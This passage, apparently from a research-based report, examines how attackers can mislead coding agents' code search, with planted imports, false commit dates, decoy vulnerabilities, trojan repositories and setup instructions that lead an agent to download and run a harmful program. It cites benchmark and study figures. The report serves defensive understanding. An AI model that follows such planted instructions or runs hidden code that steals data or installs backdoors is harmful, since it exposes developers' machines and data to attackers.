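A pointless import is different because it is in the code. *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering* (2026) points out that following a dependency requires exact name matching, which text search provides and embeddings only approximate. Exact matching finds the attacker's import as reliably as a useful one.

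The damage should still be smaller. In the earlier example, one false edge gave a graph search about 200 extra candidates. An agent reading the live files can open the imported module, see that it has nothing to do with the bug and go back, losing one or two steps. But text search doesn't show how files are connected. *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?* describes agents rediscovering these links through repeated searches, along unpredictable paths. A misleading import could waste several steps if the agent has few other clues.

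Teams can also reintroduce the risk of a falsified graph. Anthropic says some of its most sophisticated customers connect Claude Code to their own structured search tools. If such a tool reads from a stored graph, an attacker who can change the graph can mislead the agent.

### False dates without a recency formula

Live search avoids the outdated results that a stale index can return. Anthropic describes indexes that return a function weeks after the team renamed it, with no sign that the result is old. Anthropic is criticizing rival designs, and the delay can be much shorter. Cursor updates its index every five minutes, and GitHub says its own typically catches up within seconds of a new conversation. Both live search and indexes can still return outdated code that remains in the project.

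If an agent doesn't use a fixed recency weight, a false commit date no longer adds a set amount to a score. The agent reads the commit log only when it chooses to, and it can compare an old fix with the current file. But it sees the same false dates and messages as any other reader, and it may choose badly. *SWE Context Bench* (2026) tested how well agents reuse earlier work on 376 tasks related to ones in a larger set. Correctly chosen summaries worked best, while letting agents retrieve past material freely often helped little, and irrelevant material sometimes made results worse.

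Agents that search without an index may still rank some results by recency. Claude Code's search tools list the most recently modified files first, according to an unofficial description hosted on Mintlify. The modification time normally comes from the file system, and Git doesn't copy commit dates to the files it writes, so a false commit date wouldn't change the order. A trivial edit would move a file up the list, because the edited file is among the newest on the disk after the developer downloads the update.

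### What agents read when nobody attacks them

*ContextBench*, from February 2026, measures what agents read and use when they search the code themselves. Its 1,136 tasks come from 66 repositories, and the main results cover a subset of 500. No attacker planted anything in these repositories, so the results provide only a baseline for how agents behave without an attack.

The researchers ran five agents with the same model, GPT-5. Recall and precision here count individual lines of code.

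| Agent | Search method | Recall | Precision | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | Basic shell commands | 60.6% | 30.1% | 47.2% |
| Agentless | Embeddings | 46.1% | 31.8% | 45.2% |
| SWE-agent | Special tools for navigating files | 47.6% | 22.8% | 49.0% |
| OpenHands | Special tools for navigating files | 47.2% | 20.3% | 49.0% |
| Prometheus | Code graph | 58.4% | 19.5% | 51.2% |

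None of the more elaborate agents had higher recall than mini-SWE-agent, and the best one's solve rate was only four percentage points higher, a gap that could be partly due to chance. So a team can't assume that a more complex search will protect it against stuffing.

Prometheus had the lowest precision, which counts against Kodezi's claim that a graph naturally keeps irrelevant code out. But Prometheus also solved the most tasks, so GPT-5 evidently tolerates a lot of ordinary irrelevant code. Lookalike code written to mislead the model could be harder to ignore.

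*ContextBench* also compared four models using mini-SWE-agent and concluded that all four favour recall over precision. For individual lines, the figures support this only for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Devstral 2 had a recall of 40.4% and a precision of 48.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was even more selective. Reading widely reduces displacement but lets in more distractors, while a selective model reads less of the stuffed content but may stop before it reaches the useful code.

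How an agent reads code could also affect its exposure. GPT-5 took about six retrieval steps per task and read 119 lines in each, while Devstral 2 took 22 steps of 12 lines. One step spent on a planted file would use about a sixth of GPT-5's usual number of steps but less than a twentieth of Devstral 2's. On average, 71% of what Claude Sonnet 4.5 retrieved in a step was code it had already seen, so it might read the same planted function several times.

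Before submitting a patch, each agent had to list the code it considered essential. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 left out 18% and 20% of the needed code they had seen, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Devstral 2 left out 43% and 44%. The lists may be incomplete, since a model can use code without listing it. Still, context stuffing could do harm while the agent is deciding which code is essential, even if it has already found everything it needs.

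### Can running tests save the agent?

A test provides evidence that doesn't depend on how the agent found the code. In another *ContextBench* case, Prometheus retrieved two methods of a class in the Requests library but not the method that creates its objects. The resulting patch used the class incorrectly and made 26 tests fail. If planted code had displaced the missing method, an agent that ran the tests before submitting would have seen the same failures.

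Running code doesn't always correct a misleading search. OpenHands had to fix a Django time zone bug that affected several database systems. It searched for a function that appears only in the MySQL code, so it focused on that code. It couldn't run MySQL, so it reproduced the bug in SQLite, another database system. Although this showed that the bug wasn't limited to MySQL, the agent changed only the MySQL code.

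Passing tests is also weak evidence of security unless one of them checks for the vulnerability in question. The exploitable GIF code from Yu and colleagues' study passed every functional test. A patch from an agent that had lost a safeguard through displacement could also pass all its functional tests.

Tests also can't recover the time an agent spends on false leads. *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurement of this. As a defence, the researchers planted harmless code that looked vulnerable in 33 open-source projects, then gave agents a fixed budget to find real vulnerabilities. The agents could read, build and run everything.

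Across five models, agents found 38.7% to 60.4% fewer real vulnerabilities when the decoys were present. The agents spent 30.6% to 51.5% of their output tokens checking decoys. Warning an agent about possible decoys helped only partly, since it still found 37.2% fewer vulnerabilities than an agent given the same warning but no decoys.

The decoys worked because checking a suspicion takes much longer than forming one. Zhang and colleagues found that it took about 11 times as long in 300 earlier runs with one model. On average, agents formed 32 suspicions per run and began checking 24. They abandoned 63% of the checks they started.

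The same arithmetic could apply to a repair. Suppose an agent's budget covers ten checks and the bug report suggests three possible causes, including the right one. The agent can check all three. If an attacker adds 20 equally convincing causes and the agent checks them in random order, its chance of reaching the right one falls to 10/23, or 43%. The agent might run out of budget before reaching the right cause, even if it would have recognised it immediately.

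Repair agents should usually do better than this, because a bug report narrows their search, whereas an agent looking for unknown vulnerabilities has to consider the whole project. The researchers also designed their decoys to be harder to rule out than ordinary lookalikes. The 38.7% to 60.4% range therefore shows that planted code can divert agents that run code, but it is not an estimate of how often repairs fail.

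Anthropic warns that running a project's full test suite after a small change can cause timeouts and fill the context with irrelevant output. It recommends specifying which tests apply to each part of the code base.

### When the repository itself is dangerous

Running tests also means running the repository's own code, which may be malicious. In *Trojan Horse* (October 2026), Yang, Hou and colleagues hid harmful code in real projects and gave agents ordinary development tasks there. They tested Codex, Claude Code, OpenClaw and an agent from DeepSeek. They counted an attack as successful if the hidden code stole data, destroyed files, altered security settings or installed a backdoor.

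The attacks succeeded in 384 of 536 cases, or 72%. The rate ranged from 65% for Claude Code to 75% for DeepSeek's agent. These figures apply to a persistent attacker, because the researchers revised and retried failed attacks, averaging about seven trials per case.

They then tried the 384 successful repositories on other combinations of agent and model. Changing the model within the same agent moved the average success rate by 22 to 31 percentage points, while changing the agent around the same model moved it by at most nine. In all four agents, attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.8, at 28% to 29%. Yang, Hou and colleagues conclude that security depends more on the model than on the software around it. They didn't vary the search method separately, so the study can't show whether text search is safer than an index.

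In June 2026, Mozilla's researchers demonstrated an attack that needs no malicious code in the repository, according to Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents*. They built a project with normal-looking setup instructions that would lead an agent to download and run a harmful program from elsewhere. Reviewing the repository would not reveal the program, which would give the attacker control of the developer's machine.

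OpenAI's *Codex* documentation says that Codex runs with network access off by default, and that on a developer's own machine a sandbox limits which files it can change. These precautions should limit the damage from a malicious repository, but they would not stop planted code from misleading a search.

The October study and Mozilla's demonstration both concern harmful actions rather than ranking. They show that agents can trust a repository too much, but not that someone can make an agent fail only by changing which harmless code it finds.

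None of the studies and disclosures discussed so far documents a confirmed real-world case of pure retrieval manipulation, but they are not a systematic survey of incidents, so one may exist. Such a case would also be easy to miss, because an agent led to the wrong file by planted code can produce the same failed patch as one that chose the file by accident.
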